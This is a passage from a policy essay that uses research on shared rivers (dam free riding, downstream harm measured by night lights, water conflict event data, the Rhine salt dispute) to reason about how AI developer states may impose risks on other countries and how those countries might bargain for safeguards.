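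Their equations include a constant for every river basin and every country, along with the characteristics of each area, such as its size. The result therefore can't be due solely to some basins being better suited to dams or some governments being keener to build them. The equations still showed free riding, with dams more common in areas some distance upstream of a foreign country. In some of the equations the effect was weaker right beside the border, probably because a dam there gives the neighbour some of its benefits as well as its costs.

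Olmstead and Sigman argue that a government is more likely to go ahead with a dam when others bear part of the harm, not that governments look for sites where they can hurt a neighbour. By the same reasoning, a state that develops AI could approve too much risk without any ill will, if it weighs jobs, tax revenue and military advantage at home against only the harm at home.

Olmstead and Sigman also found some evidence that water treaties and financing from international lenders reduce the effect. They call it suggestive, and there are good reasons for caution. Only 156 of the dams had World Bank funding, and states that sign a water treaty may be the ones that would have treated each other well anyway. Olmstead and Sigman try to allow for this by modelling which states sign.

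The study's main limit is that it counts dams but doesn't measure their effects. A dam that prevents floods can help the country downstream, and a government that ignores its neighbours will build too few of those. Finding out whether people downstream end up poorer requires measuring outcomes there.

### Flow share, and what dams cost the people below them

In *Dam Thy Neighbor* (2025), Claire Fan of the University of Chicago studied this question worldwide, using 1,525 dams completed between 2001 and 2013 in 63 countries. Of these, 543 are upstream of at least one foreign country. Fan measured economic activity by brightness at night, which satellites record almost everywhere on a scale from 0 to 63. She divided the land within 25 kilometres of the dammed rivers into squares of roughly 30 square kilometres, kept the 75,000 or so with at least 100 inhabitants, and tracked their brightness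 from 1992 to 2013.

The difficulty is finding places to compare them with. Towns on large rivers grow differently from towns away from them, and even places on dammed and undammed rivers in the same district were on different paths before the dams. Fan's solution is a measure called flow share, the fraction of a place's usual river water that comes from the dammed branch:

flow share = flow of the dammed branch ÷ flow of the river at that place, both from before the dam

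Suppose a dam closes a branch that used to carry 60 cubic metres of water a second. The flow share is the percentage of the river's usual flow that came from that branch, so just below the dam it is 100%. Further down, an undammed tributary adds 20, so the river there used to carry 80 and the flow share is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. A second tributary adds another 40, which brings the usual flow to 120 and the flow share down to 60 ÷ 120, or 50%. By this measure, the dam affects people below the second tributary half as much as people just below the dam.

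Fan then compares squares in the same county (or the local equivalent, such as an Indian district) whose flow shares differ. In simplified form, the equation is

lights in a square in a given year = β × flow share behind finished dams + a constant for the square + a constant for the county in that year + error

The coefficient β is the change in lights when the flow share goes from zero to 100%. The constant for the square removes lasting differences between places. The county constant removes anything that affects the whole county in a given year, such as a recession or, if it reaches the county evenly, the benefit of the dam's electricity. So β measures only the harm or benefit that travels through the water, not whether the dam was worth building.

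Hydroelectric dams, the main type in recent construction, reduced night-time lights downstream. At the average flow share, the loss by 2013 was 0.06 points, about 2% of the average growth in lights since 2001. Before construction, lights had followed similar trends in places with high and low flow shares, and a gap became clear about two years after a dam was finished. On irrigated farmland the loss was about 4% of growth, presumably because hydropower operators hold water back in the dry season, when farmers need it. Other types of dams had no clear effect on average.

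The harm also extended far downstream. An extra unit of flow share did about as much damage there as it did close to the dam, until the dammed branch supplied less than about a fifth of the river's flow. The Lancang, the Chinese part of the Mekong, supplies 16% of the river's total flow. Fan concludes that China's dams there probably have a measurable effect on most of the basin above the delta.

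Foreign dams upstream had a larger effect than domestic ones, with a β of −0.81 compared with −0.29. Foreign dams are usually further away, so the average square had a flow share of only 5% from them, against 10% from domestic dams. Even so, the average loss from foreign dams was greater, at 0.042 points compared with 0.030. However, the margins of error on the two estimates overlap. When Fan uses a more cautious method, which allows for errors that are similar across a whole country, the domestic effect is no longer distinguishable from zero, but the foreign one still is. The evidence that foreign dams do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do nearly three times as much harm as domestic ones.

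### When relations between the two states are good

Fan's most original result concerns the 106 pairs of countries in which one has a dam upstream of the other. Scholars of international relations disagree about what makes states cooperate, so Fan tested four measures from different theories. One is the size of the downstream economy relative to the upstream one, as a sign of which country can put pressure on the other. The others are how similarly the two countries vote in the United Nations General Assembly, whether both are democracies or both autocracies, and how many of 51 prominent international organisations they both belong to.

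This table gives the estimated change in lights at the average flow share from foreign dams. For dams in the same country, the estimate from the same equations is about −0.03.

| Measure of relations | Least favourable pair | Median pair | Most favourable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size of the downstream economy | −0.035 | −0.035 | +0.012 |
| Similar votes at the United Nations | −0.180 | −0.019 | −0.001 |
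| Same type of regime | −0.090 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Shared international organisations | −0.096 | −0.016 | +0.064 |

On three of the measures, the harm is large where relations are poor and close to zero where they are at the median or better. The row for organisations comes from a formula in which β for a foreign dam is −3.789 + 0.193 × the number of shared memberships. North and South Korea share 10, the fewest of any pair, which gives −1.86. Turkey and Georgia share 18, the median, which gives −0.32. The harm reaches zero at just under 20. Austria and the Netherlands share 26, and for them the formula implies that foreign dams help, though this may only be because the straight line extends beyond the range where it fits well.

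With the economic measure, by contrast, the harm hardly shrinks between the least favourable pair, China and Laos, and the median one, Burkina Faso and Benin. Fan's estimates imply that it disappears only when the downstream economy is nearly ten times the size of the upstream one, as with India below Bhutan. Simpler versions of the measure, which record only whether one economy is at least a fifth larger than the other, show no clear effect. If size worked the same way in AI, it would protect no exposed state, because none has an economy ten times the size of the United States' or China's.

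Trade does not clearly restrain upstream states either. Fan tried four measures of trade between the two countries, and none had a statistically clear effect. Sigman's earlier trade paper found that, outside the European Union, a 10% increase in the importance of trade with the downstream country went with 1.4% less pollution at stations below the border. But a later version, *International Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources*, finds "little evidence" of an effect. The river studies give little reason to expect a developer state to treat an exposed state better because it is a valuable customer.

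When Fan put all four measures into one equation, only shared membership of international organisations kept a clear effect. The estimated effect of similar voting at the United Nations changed sign, but it is too imprecise to mean much. Two autocracies did about as well as two democracies, so the benefit came from having the same type of regime rather than from democracy.

### How far to trust the result

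The lights data end in 2013. Some of the dams that governments now argue about most, such as Ethiopia's on the Nile, are newer than that, and a study that measured relations mostly in the 1990s can't show whether shared memberships still do as much good. The older satellites also detected urban growth better than rural change, which is a limitation because Fan's main channel is irrigated farming. Air pollution, Fan's second measure of economic activity, gave similar but noisier results. The study also doesn't measure changes in the water itself, because no worldwide record of flow below each dam exists. It uses flow share to measure how exposed a place is, and infers what the dam's operators did from the effect on lights.

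A global average can also hide a lot of variation. Fan cites Yu-Hsiang Lei's study of the Mekong, which found that Chinese dams helped or hurt farming in Southeast Asia depending on the climate.

A more serious problem is that ties between countries are not randomly assigned. Besides their shared memberships, Austria and the Netherlands have had decades of peace, capable civil services and, since 1995, European Union law in common. Any of these could make an upstream government more considerate, in which case the number of shared organisations would be only a sign of the cause. Fan's 51 organisations include 13 United Nations bodies and five regional development banks, and most have little to do with rivers. It would be rash to conclude that two hostile neighbours could protect their farmers by joining a few more of them.

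Fan tried to deal with this in two ways. The first allows for the possibility that well-connected countries cope better with shocks. Fan estimated how much each country's lights had dimmed in dry and wet years before 2001, added this estimate to the equation, and found that shared memberships mattered as much as before. This is a good answer to the worry about the downstream country, but the upstream countries in well-connected pairs might still differ from others, for instance because they build dams with smaller reservoirs for reasons unrelated to shared memberships.

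The second attempt uses a database of news reports to follow each pair of countries from year to year, so permanent features of the pair cannot explain the result. The estimates again link friendlier dealings to less harm, but none is statistically distinguishable from no effect. Fan suggests that much of a dam's impact is fixed once it has been designed and built, so a later improvement in relations changes little. That is plausible, but one would expect the same result if relations were not the real cause.

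The best-supported finding is that upstream states harm their neighbours where relations are poor, which holds on every measure of relations. The evidence can reasonably be read as showing that good relations remove this harm, but the importance of international organisations in particular is less certain.

### A flow share for AI

Fan's measure suggests a way to assess how exposed a country is to decisions made in one developer state. The following illustration does not come from Fan, and its numbers are invented.

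The simplest version is the share of a country's AI use that one foreign state supplies. Suppose people and firms in a country send 120 million requests a month to AI models. American companies host the models that receive 60 million of these, Chinese companies host those that receive 20 million, and the other 40 million go to an open-weight model running on servers inside the country. The American share is 60 ÷ 120, or 50%, and the Chinese share is 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%. The domestic servers reduce the country's dependence on both states, much as a tributary that joins a river below a dam reduces the dam's effect on the flow downstream.

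But if a Chinese laboratory trained the open-weight model, the Chinese share by origin is 60 ÷ 120, also 50%. The right figure depends on the harm. For the risk that a foreign government or company will cut off access or raise prices, the share should be based on who hosts the model. For the risk of a hidden flaw or political slant from training, it should be based on who trained it. Rivers don't have this ambiguity, because whoever controls the dam controls the water behind it.

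Calculating either share would require figures on AI use by country and by supplier, going back to before the event under study. Estimates of how many people use AI are a start, but they don't by themselves separate one supplier from another. Suppliers have logs, but everyone who reaches an American model through a local company's app may appear in them as one big customer, and they don't cover open-weight models on private servers. The requests would also need to be weighted, since a hospital that relies on a model to check prescriptions is more exposed than a student who uses it to plan a holiday.

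Fan's method also needs variation inside a country. One could compare industries or regions that relied on a particular state's models to different degrees, before and after something changed at the source:

outcome in a region in a given month = β × share of earlier AI use supplied by the state × (1 after the change, 0 before) + a constant for the region + a constant for the country in that month + error

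The change might be a price rise, a long outage or the withdrawal of a model. The study of Italy's month without ChatGPT had to compare programmers in Italy with programmers abroad. Regional shares would allow a comparison within Italy, with the country's economy and politics held constant.

Two differences from rivers would weaken the estimate. Firms choose their AI suppliers, unlike towns, which don't choose the tributaries that feed their river, and the firms that choose the most advanced foreign model are probably unusual in other ways. Users can also switch, which a farmer below a dam can't do. If half of a country's requests go to American models and those become unavailable, many users will be on another model the same afternoon. A 50% share in AI may therefore mean much less exposure than a 50% share on a river, at least where the alternatives are good and have spare capacity.

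A larger problem is that much of the harm doesn't come through a country's own use of AI. A poor country with few AI users could have a flow share near zero by the simple definition and still lose a great deal. For crimes like the theft of Mexican government records, the relevant share is the proportion of attacks on a country that used models from a given state, which victims can rarely tell. For lost outsourcing contracts, it is the proportion of a country's export earnings that comes from tasks foreign clients could hand to a model. At least three separate shares would be necessary, for dependence on a supplier, exposure to crime and lost export work, and there is no reason to expect them to rank countries in the same order.

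Fan's finding about relations would be even harder to test for AI. Fan's data covered 63 dam-building countries, so relations could vary with both the builder and its neighbour. With only two developer states, nearly all the variation would come from the exposed states. A dam's operator can also release water for one particular neighbour, whereas a safeguard in an AI model generally protects people in every country that uses it. If the United States required stricter testing because Britain asked for it, Kenya would gain as well, and a comparison between pairs of countries would show no benefit from Britain's good relations. It could detect only what a developer state does for one country at a time, such as keeping that country's access open, warning it of an incident or helping its police find a thief.

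## Do shared rivers lead to conflict or to cooperation?

An upstream state that harms its neighbours gives them a reason to quarrel with it. In the 1990s many writers expected such quarrels to end in war, and in 1995 Ismail Serageldin, then a vice-president of the World Bank, predicted that the wars of the next century would be about water. Most of the evidence for this view came from case studies of the most troubled rivers, such as the Jordan and the Nile, and these cases are a poor guide to how states usually behave.

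Researchers at Oregon State University therefore tried to record every friendly or hostile act between states over shared rivers. *Conflict and Cooperation over International Freshwater Resources*, by Yoffe, Wolf and Giordano, presents the results of this project, called Basins at Risk.

### Scoring fifty years of dealings

Political scientists call the method event data. Researchers read large numbers of news reports, treat each reported dealing between two or more states as an event, and score how hostile or friendly it was. About half the events in the project came from the team's own searches of news databases, and the rest from older datasets, histories and case studies. The events date from 1948 to 1999 and involve 124 countries and 122 river basins.

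The team counted an event only if it was between states that share a basin and concerned the water itself, whether its scarcity or its management, as in flood control. They left out wartime attacks on waterworks, disputes about river borders and shipping, and quarrels inside one country. They then scored each event from −7 to +7.

| Score | What earns it | Events |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | Formal declaration of war over water | 0 |
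| −6 | Extensive acts of war | 21 |
| −5 | Small military acts | 16 |
| −4 | Hostile political or military acts | 6 |
| −3 | Hostile diplomatic or economic acts, such as building a dam despite a neighbour's protests | 50 |
| −2 | Strong official hostility in words | 164 |
| −1 | Mild discord in words | 250 |
| 0 | Neutral acts | 96 |
| +1 | Minor official talks or mild support in words | 438 |
| +2 | Official support in words | 190 |
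| +3 | Scientific or cultural agreement, working groups | 170 |
| +4 | Economic or technical agreement, joint projects | 266 |
| +5 | Military or economic support | 7 |
| +6 | Water treaty or major alliance | 157 |
| +7 | Two states voluntarily become one | 0 |

For example, Argentina and Paraguay's 1973 agreement to build a dam together scored +4, and Bangladesh's 1976 protest to the United Nations about India's use of the Ganges scored −2.

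Of the 1,831 events, 67% were cooperative, 28% were conflictive and the rest were neutral. Only 37, or 2%, involved military force. Nineteen of the 21 most violent events were about the amount of water and the other two were about infrastructure such as dams. These two issues account for 86% of all conflictive events, while pollution accounts for only 5%.

Counting pairs of countries instead of events makes cooperation look even more common, at 78% of the total, because a treaty often binds several countries at once. The 157 treaties produced 490 pairings, while each of the 21 most violent events involved just two states.

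### The predictors that failed

The team next tried to explain why some basins and countries had worse relations over water than others, which required an average score for each. A simple average would treat the step from a mild protest to a strong one as equal to the step from a skirmish to a war, so they gave extreme events more weight. Their weights amount to raising the size of each score to the power of about 2.7, so that a mild protest counts as −1, a strong official protest as −6.6 and a treaty as +130.4.

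Most of the factors commonly thought to cause conflict over shared rivers did not explain it. Basins in dry climates were about as cooperative as most others, and neither water per person nor a country's dependence on farming or hydropower had a clear link to conflict. Democracies were not generally more cooperative than autocracies, and governments in transition were no more aggressive over water than stable ones.

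The evidence on relative power is less clear. *Geography of international water conflict and cooperation* (Yoffe, Fiske and colleagues, 2004) lists it among the factors with no significant link to conflict. But the project's detailed results show that pairs of countries with a wider gap in income per person had somewhat worse relations over water, though the gap explained only 2% of the variation. Poverty and high population density also had small effects. The strongest single predictor, how friendly a country's relations were in general, explained 12%, which fits Fan's later finding that dams do more harm downstream where the two states are on poor terms.

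Climate may matter more than it appears to in averages. In follow-up work described in the 2004 paper, researchers examined extreme events separately and found that arid regions had more of both the most hostile and the most cooperative events. These cancel out in an average, so the basin looks moderate.

### Change that outruns institutions

The explanation that held up best was the team's own hypothesis that disputes become more likely and more intense as change in a basin outpaces its institutions' ability to absorb it. A large dam can alter a river within a few years. If the states already have a treaty and meet regularly, they can argue about how to fill the reservoir. Otherwise, the downstream government may first learn of the plan from a news report.

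To test this, the team used two measures of change. For physical change, they counted dams per 1,000 square kilometres of basin. This number alone was barely related to conflict, but a pattern appeared when they separated basins with a water treaty from those without one, as these average scores show.

| | Few dams for the basin's size | Many dams for the basin's size |
|---|---|---|
| No water treaty | +2.8 | +2.5 |
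| Water treaty | +3.8 | +4.2 |

Where states had built many dams, those with a treaty had much better relations. Even the group with the worst relations was cooperative on average, so the finding is about how well neighbours get along and provides little evidence about war.

The second measure was sudden political change. When an empire breaks up, a river that one government used to manage may flow through several new countries, as happened around the Aral Sea after the Soviet collapse. Countries in the Middle East and South Asia cooperated very little from 1948 to 1970, after Britain withdrew. Cooperation in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union fell sharply in the 1990s. Worldwide, more than 80% of events were cooperative between 1971 and 1986, compared with 60% to 64% in the periods before and after.

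As in Olmstead and Sigman's study of dams, the states that sign treaties may be the friendlier ones. The team checked this and found that pairs that later signed a treaty had an average score of 2.5 before their first one, almost the same as the 2.6 of pairs that never signed. Relations improved in the three years after signing. This reasonably answers the concern, but governments usually sign when they have already decided to settle a dispute, so relations might have improved without a treaty.

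The scoring also accounts for some of the gap between the rows of the table. A treaty is itself an event worth +6. The team removed each basin's first treaty from the comparison but kept later ones, and states that sign one treaty often sign more.

The evidence on speed is even weaker. Dams per square kilometre measures how much states have built, not how fast, so a basin that filled with dams over a century looks the same as one that filled in a decade. The team also did not run a formal statistical test on the combination of dams and treaties, or put their explanations into one equation. They therefore tested the surviving hypothesis less strictly than several that failed. It is still the best explanation the project found, and the evidence from collapsing empires supports it independently of the dam data.

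### What the counts can bear

Verbal statements make up 57% of the events, and critics reasonably ask whether a polite communiqué should be counted alongside a treaty. Removing every verbal and neutral event leaves 693 actions, of which 600 (87%) were cooperative. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on polite words, and states are, if anything, more hostile in their statements about rivers than in their actions.

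The averages are more fragile, because the timing of a single treaty can make a hostile pair of states look friendly. Suppose two states exchange 20 strong official protests and sign one treaty in the same year. The protests total −132 and the treaty scores +130, so the year comes out at about zero. If the treaty instead comes a year after the protests, the team's method averages each year separately and then averages the two years. Converted back to the original scale, the result is about +4.6, which is better than a typical joint project.

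News reports also leave gaps. The Middle East and North Africa supplied 531 events, more than any other region, but some cooperation there, such as Israel and Jordan's secret talks on the Jordan river, never reached the newspapers. Reports were much easier to search by the 1990s than in the 1950s, so Yoffe and colleagues warn that a growing number of events does not necessarily mean more conflict or cooperation. The scale also mostly measures what governments do. In 1999, herdsmen in a Malian village refused to let a Mauritanian horseman use a watering hole. He returned with his clansmen and attacked the village, and 13 people died in the attack and the retaliation. The event scored −3, the same as an upstream state reducing its neighbour's water.

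A treaty also scores +6 whether or not its terms are fair. Turgul, McCracken and colleagues, including Wolf, accept this criticism in *Reflections on transboundary water conflict and cooperation trends* (2024). They note that some arrangements look cooperative on paper but strongly favour the most powerful state in the basin. The 1959 Nile agreement between Egypt and Sudan meets the definition of a +6 event, although upstream states call it unfair.

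Looking ahead, the team also used its findings to pick out 29 basins that deserved closer study, based on poverty, crowding, bad relations, planned dams, missing treaties and politically active minorities. Bernauer and Böhmelt's *Basins at Risk* repeated the exercise with different data and stricter methods. It used events from 1997 to 2007, all from the same kind of news source, and tested 16 possible causes together. It identified 44 basins at risk, only six of which were on the original list.

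Their forecasts also call for caution. The model put all 13 cases of conflict from 2005 to 2007 into its "most likely" group, but that group was the top three-fifths of all cases. In a harder test, they repeatedly withheld a quarter of the data and used the model to predict it. The model scored 0.66 for conflict and 0.80 for cooperation, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The data contained too few cases of conflict, 31 in the first eight years, to train a model well. They also expected that the Indus might see more cooperation, but India has since suspended its water treaty with Pakistan.

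Bernauer and Böhmelt didn't test the hypothesis about change and institutions. They left out treaties and dam projects because the scale already counts these as events. Their results give strong reason to distrust the list of 29 basins, but they neither support nor undermine the hypothesis behind it.

### Signs that disputes are rising

The Oregon database now contains about 6,400 interactions up to 2008. *Tracking Conflict and Cooperation Over the World's International Freshwater Resources* (Caplan, McCracken and colleagues, 2023) reports that 77% were cooperative and 19% conflictive, with a slight increase in conflict since 2000, mostly over water quantity or dams that one state builds alone. *Transforming Water Conflicts* (Wolf, 2025) also concludes that disputes seem to be increasing, although conflict between states remains mostly verbal. Events after 2008 are still missing from the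 database. The relaunch in August 2024 added new treaties and river organisations, but automatic updates of events were still to come, according to IHE Delft's *Updated Transboundary Freshwater Diplomacy Database Explorer launched at World Water Week*.

A separate team has extended the record to 2019, and in its data conflict events outnumbered cooperative ones in 2017. CSIS's *What Causes Water Conflict?* goes further than the data support when it concludes that clashes between states have exceeded cooperation since then. Cooperation is still far more common over the whole period, and many of the African events are fights between farmers and herders, in which governments may have had no part. Kåresdotter, who led the team's work, still considers water wars unlikely.

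The Pacific Institute (2025), a Californian research group, counted 420 violent events connected with water in 2024, compared with 24 in 2000. However, 61% of the 2024 events were attacks on water systems, which the Basins at Risk project leaves out when they are part of a war, and more than a quarter were linked to the wars in Ukraine and between Israelis and Palestinians. Disputes over access to water or control of it made up 34%. Violent events within countries far outnumber those between them. The count also depends partly on media reports (Pacific Institute, *Definitions Methods Sources*), so better coverage probably accounts for some of the growth.

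Even allowing for that, the rise is too large to dismiss. *Water, war, and peace* (Gleick, 2026) lists bombed desalination plants in the Middle East, destroyed dams in the Russia–Ukraine war and deadly disputes over access to water in Chad. People increasingly attack water systems during wars and fight over water locally, but none of this evidence shows that states have started going to war for it.

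Meanwhile, states are creating fewer institutions. Turgul and colleagues report that states signed more than 120 water agreements in the 1990s, slightly over 80 in the 2000s and slightly over 40 in the 2010s. Some decline is natural once the busiest rivers have treaties. But New Security Beat's *Water Cooperation is Under Threat* (2026), by the researchers who lead the Oregon database, reports that more than a third of shared basins still have little or no arrangement of any kind. The hypothesis would predict more disputes now, because climate change and new dams are altering rivers while states build institutions more slowly. The slight rise in conflict is consistent with that prediction but does not test it.

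### AI's pace against the pace of institutions

None of these researchers applies the hypothesis to AI, so the comparison is an inference from their work. If the hypothesis carries over, the risk of serious disputes depends less on how powerful AI is than on how quickly it changes compared with the institutions that deal with it.

The best recent measure of that speed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Other companies may differ, as Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own progress.

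Lawmaking has not sped up to match. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the first duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. The EU already had a parliament, a court and a civil service. Worldwide agreement takes much longer. The United Nations asked its legal experts to start work on the law of shared rivers in 1970, adopted a convention in 1997 and waited until 2014 for enough states to ratify it.

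If governments needed three years to agree on a rule about frontier models, the rule would take effect when the models were three years more advanced. At double the earlier pace, the models would have advanced as much as they used to in six years, and the rule might address problems that no longer matter most. Governments can act faster when they don't need anyone else's consent. Britain, for example, announced its AI institute less than a year after ChatGPT's release. But a national institute has no authority over a company in California or Hangzhou, and an exposed state most needs an institution that does.

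River states usually get more warning than states affected by AI. A large dam takes years to build, in a place that satellites can watch, and Caplan and colleagues suggest treating a planned dam with no agreement on its effects as an early sign of trouble. South Korea's A.X K1 model trained for only about 73 days. Data centres would be a closer match for dams, since they take longer to build than a model takes to train and are hard to hide, but nobody can tell from the building what a company will train inside it. The METR estimate depended on access that Anthropic granted, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

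The comparison should be less worrying for two reasons. River conflicts are overwhelmingly about dividing water and building dams, whereas AI harms, except in disputes over scarce chips, are more like pollution, which has rarely caused serious conflict between states. River disputes also typically involve protests rather than battles. AI might therefore lead to more formal complaints, blocked services and abandoned talks between exposed and developer states, but violence seems very unlikely.

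The two speeds also have no common unit. METR measures performance on tasks, while the hypothesis concerns change that neighbours have to absorb. A model can improve greatly on a test without changing much in Kenya or Chile. The hypothesis also gives no threshold at which change becomes too fast. It can support the claim that disputes become more likely if the pace doubles and institutions stay the same, but not a forecast of when or where they will happen.

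### Measuring capacity before a crisis

Institutional capacity, the other half of the comparison, is even harder to measure. Yoffe and colleagues define it broadly, to include economic strength, general friendliness, treaties, joint water bodies, and the stability and type of governments. With so many factors, researchers can explain almost any outcome afterwards, by calling institutions too weak if two states quarrel over a dam and strong enough if they don't. To avoid this circular reasoning, they have to measure capacity before they know what happened.

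Counting treaties and river institutions is the simplest way to measure cooperation, but the count can include ones that no longer work. In 2004 Yoffe and colleagues cited the Indus Waters Treaty as one that had survived decades of hostility between India and Pakistan. By January 2026, according to New Security Beat, its commission had not met for several years and India was holding the treaty in abeyance. The Niger Basin Authority still exists, but member states have not paid what they promised, and it lacks the money and staff to do its job.

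AI has the same problem with less history to go on. Many governments now have an AI strategy and an office responsible for it, but few of those offices have handled a serious incident. Britain's institute quickly contained its own hacking incident in July 2026, which is good evidence of capacity that nobody could have found in its budget or founding documents. But the institute controlled the machines involved, so the incident doesn't show what it could do about a model running on a foreign company's servers.

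Some parts of capacity are visible in advance. An outsider can find out whether a government has an office that receives reports of AI incidents, whether foreign companies have any duty to answer it, and how long its hospitals and tax offices take to install an urgent security update. A rehearsal would reveal more. An exposed state and a developer could simulate a thief using a hosted model to steal government records, and time how long it takes the right person at the company to cut off the thief's account. But companies and governments will probably cooperate better in a drill than in a real case where they might be sued, so even a good rehearsal would underestimate the response time.

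## Why would an upstream state limit harm it does not suffer?

Even a well-prepared exposed state needs the developer state to act, which often hurts the developer state's own companies. International courts can usually hear a case only if both sides accept their authority, so a state suffering one-way harm, on a river or from AI, mostly has to offer money, trade a concession on another issue, or make threats.

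*Situation Structure and Institutional Design* (Mitchell and Keilbach 2001) connects this choice to the kind of treaty states write. When two states harm each other, each can promise to stop if the other does, so the treaty can deal with the pollution alone. When harm runs only one way, the victim has no harm of its own to stop in return, and states tend to bring in other issues. Victims stronger than the polluter tend to use sanctions, which the paper calls coercion, and weaker victims tend to offer rewards, which it calls exchange.

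If the same holds for AI, most exposed states will have to offer rewards, although a few could threaten to withhold chips or machinery. The United States and China, which can harm each other, could make a narrow deal without either paying the other.

### A bargain over one safeguard

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the people involved in a harm will reach the outcome with the greatest total value, whoever holds the right at the start. An invented example applies this to AI and shows what happens when bargaining is not free.

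A developer state gains 10 by letting its companies skip a safeguard, because they can release models sooner. Each of five exposed states loses 4 as a result, for a total of 20. No law requires the safeguard, and it cannot protect one of the five states without protecting them all.

If the exposed states offer more than 10 in total, the developer state does better by applying the safeguard. If they pay less than 20 and split the total evenly, each pays less than the 4 it saves. Any total between 10 and 20 therefore leaves all six states better off.

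No exposed state will pay alone, because it would have to spend more than 10 to save 4. Two states can save only 8 between them, but three can save 12, so at least three must share the payment. The table shows how they fare at a price of 11, compared with having no safeguard.

| States that pay | Share of each payer | Gain of each payer | Gain of each state that doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.20 | 1.80 | – |
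| 4 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.50 | −1.50 | 4 |

When all five pay, any one of them would do better by pulling out, since the other four would still find the deal worthwhile. The same is true of a group of four. In a group of three, no state can leave without ending the deal, so the three may keep paying while the other two benefit without paying. But every state would rather be one of those two, and if each waits for the others to pay, the safeguard may never be put in place. The five could declare that nobody pays unless everybody does, but a state that wanted to hold out might not believe them, because any three of the others would still have a reason to go ahead.

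Now suppose the polluter pays, so the developer state must compensate everyone it harms. Skipping the safeguard would gain it 10 but require 20 in compensation, so it applies the safeguard. Coase's point is that the developer state applies the safeguard under either rule if bargaining is free. Under the polluter-pays rule, though, it is 11 worse off than when the exposed states paid it, and they are 11 better off in total.

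When bargaining is not free, the rule can also determine whether the safeguard is adopted. Under "the polluter pays", exposed states don't need to collect money from one another, and each has its own reason to press a claim. But at least three of them must succeed. If only two can prove their losses, the developer state pays them 8 in total and still comes out 2 ahead by skipping the safeguard.

So far everyone could see whether the developer state had kept its word. Suppose instead that an inspector catches a skipped safeguard with probability q, and that the exposed states pay a total of T only if the inspector finds nothing wrong. The developer state gets T if it applies the safeguard and 10 + (1 − q) × T if it skips it. Applying it is better only if

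q × T > 10

If all five states contribute, T can be almost 20, so the inspector needs to catch slightly more than half of violations. If only three contribute, T can't exceed 12, and the inspector needs to catch more than five in six. Weak inspection is therefore most harmful to small groups of contributors, which free riding tends to produce.

Under "the polluter pays", the developer state pays only if its victims can prove their case. It expects to pay 20 multiplied by the chance that they can, so that chance also has to be more than half for the state to have a reason to limit the harm. This is hard to achieve for AI-assisted crime, since victims can rarely tell which model the criminal used.

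### Paying France to keep its salt

France's state-owned potash mines in Alsace began discharging waste salt into the Rhine in 1931. The Netherlands, at the river's mouth, draws about 65% of its fresh water from the Rhine. The salt spoiled the taste of drinking water, corroded pipes and threatened greenhouse crops. *International water negotiations under asymmetry* (Dieperink, 2010) uses archives and interviews to trace the resulting dispute until it ended in 2004.

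France had little reason to stop the dumping. It was the cheapest option for the mines, which were a major employer. French and German officials also argued that the Dutch problem came from living in a low delta with salty groundwater. Dutch diplomats looked for another issue on which France needed their support, but the two countries agreed on issues such as European farm policy. The Dutch also weren't sure they would win in court. So they informally gave up the principle that the polluter pays and offered money.

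In 1972, ministers agreed that France would keep 60 kilograms of chloride a second out of the Rhine, at a cost of 100 million francs. The Netherlands would pay 34%, France and Germany 30% each, and Switzerland 6%. Germany had salty discharges of its own and wanted to avoid Dutch complaints about them. Switzerland lies upstream of the French mines and gained nothing from cleaner water below them. Dieperink attributes its contribution to solidarity.

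These sums fit the example fairly well. The Dutch put their damage at about 11 million euros in today's currency, and the whole project was expected to cost about 15 million. On those figures, the Netherlands would not have paid for it alone, but a third of the cost was well below the damage. The comparison is rough, because Dieperink doesn't say what period the damage covers.

The money achieved very little. A 1976 treaty set aside 132 million francs for the first 20 kilograms of salt a second, which France would inject deep underground. The other three countries paid soon afterwards. But people in Alsace feared for their groundwater, and in 1979 the French government decided not to put the treaty to parliament, so the Dutch recalled their ambassador. The treaty took effect in 1985. Within a year, drillers found that the rock at one site could not absorb enough salt, and protesters occupied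 another site. France then proposed storing the salt above ground for 816 million francs. In 1988 the Rhine ministers rejected the next phase as too inefficient and costly, according to *The Chlorides Convention*, the account published by the river commission, the ICPR.

The last deal, in 1991, was cheaper and gave each side more of what it wanted. France would store salt only when the concentration at the Dutch border was too high, at a cost of at most 400 million francs, and could release it later. Another 100 million francs would go to works inside the Netherlands to keep brackish water away from a drinking-water intake. The countries split the costs in the same shares as in 1972.

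By the end of 1998, France had stored an average of 3.8 kilograms of chloride a second, about 1% of the amount that crossed the Dutch border at the peak in 1985. The Dutch had kept paying in advance, and in 2004 a tribunal ordered France to return about 119 million francs. Chloride in the river still fell a great deal. Dieperink attributes this mainly to cuts by other polluters, some perhaps due to a promise in the agreements not to increase discharges, and to mild winters, when less road salt reached the river.

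Dieperink still considers the payments the most important Dutch strategy, because France accepted some responsibility for a solution when it accepted the money. That is plausible, but accepting some responsibility is a low standard. Tarlock, in *Promoting effective water management cooperation among riparian nations*, counts a payment to forgo a water use as real cooperation but wants states to judge cooperation by measurable benefits. By that standard, decades of bargaining over 1% of the salt achieved little.

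### What a payment reveals about rights

Other downstream states have paid, as the Dutch did. Dinar (2005), in *Patterns of Engagement*, collected more than 250 water agreements and used the payments in them to infer which rights states had in practice. By this reasoning, if a downstream state pays its neighbour to pollute less, the neighbour had a right to pollute in practice, even if the law required it to avoid harm. Dieperink cites a later study by Dinar in which downstream states used side payments in 22 of 27 treaties about one-way pollution.

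Dinar also compared 39 agreements on rivers that cross a border once with nine on rivers that form a border. States often compromised between the principle that an upstream state may do as it likes and the principle that it must do no harm, and the payments followed neither extreme. On the Rhine, for example, France received money for storing its salt but also paid 30% of the cost.

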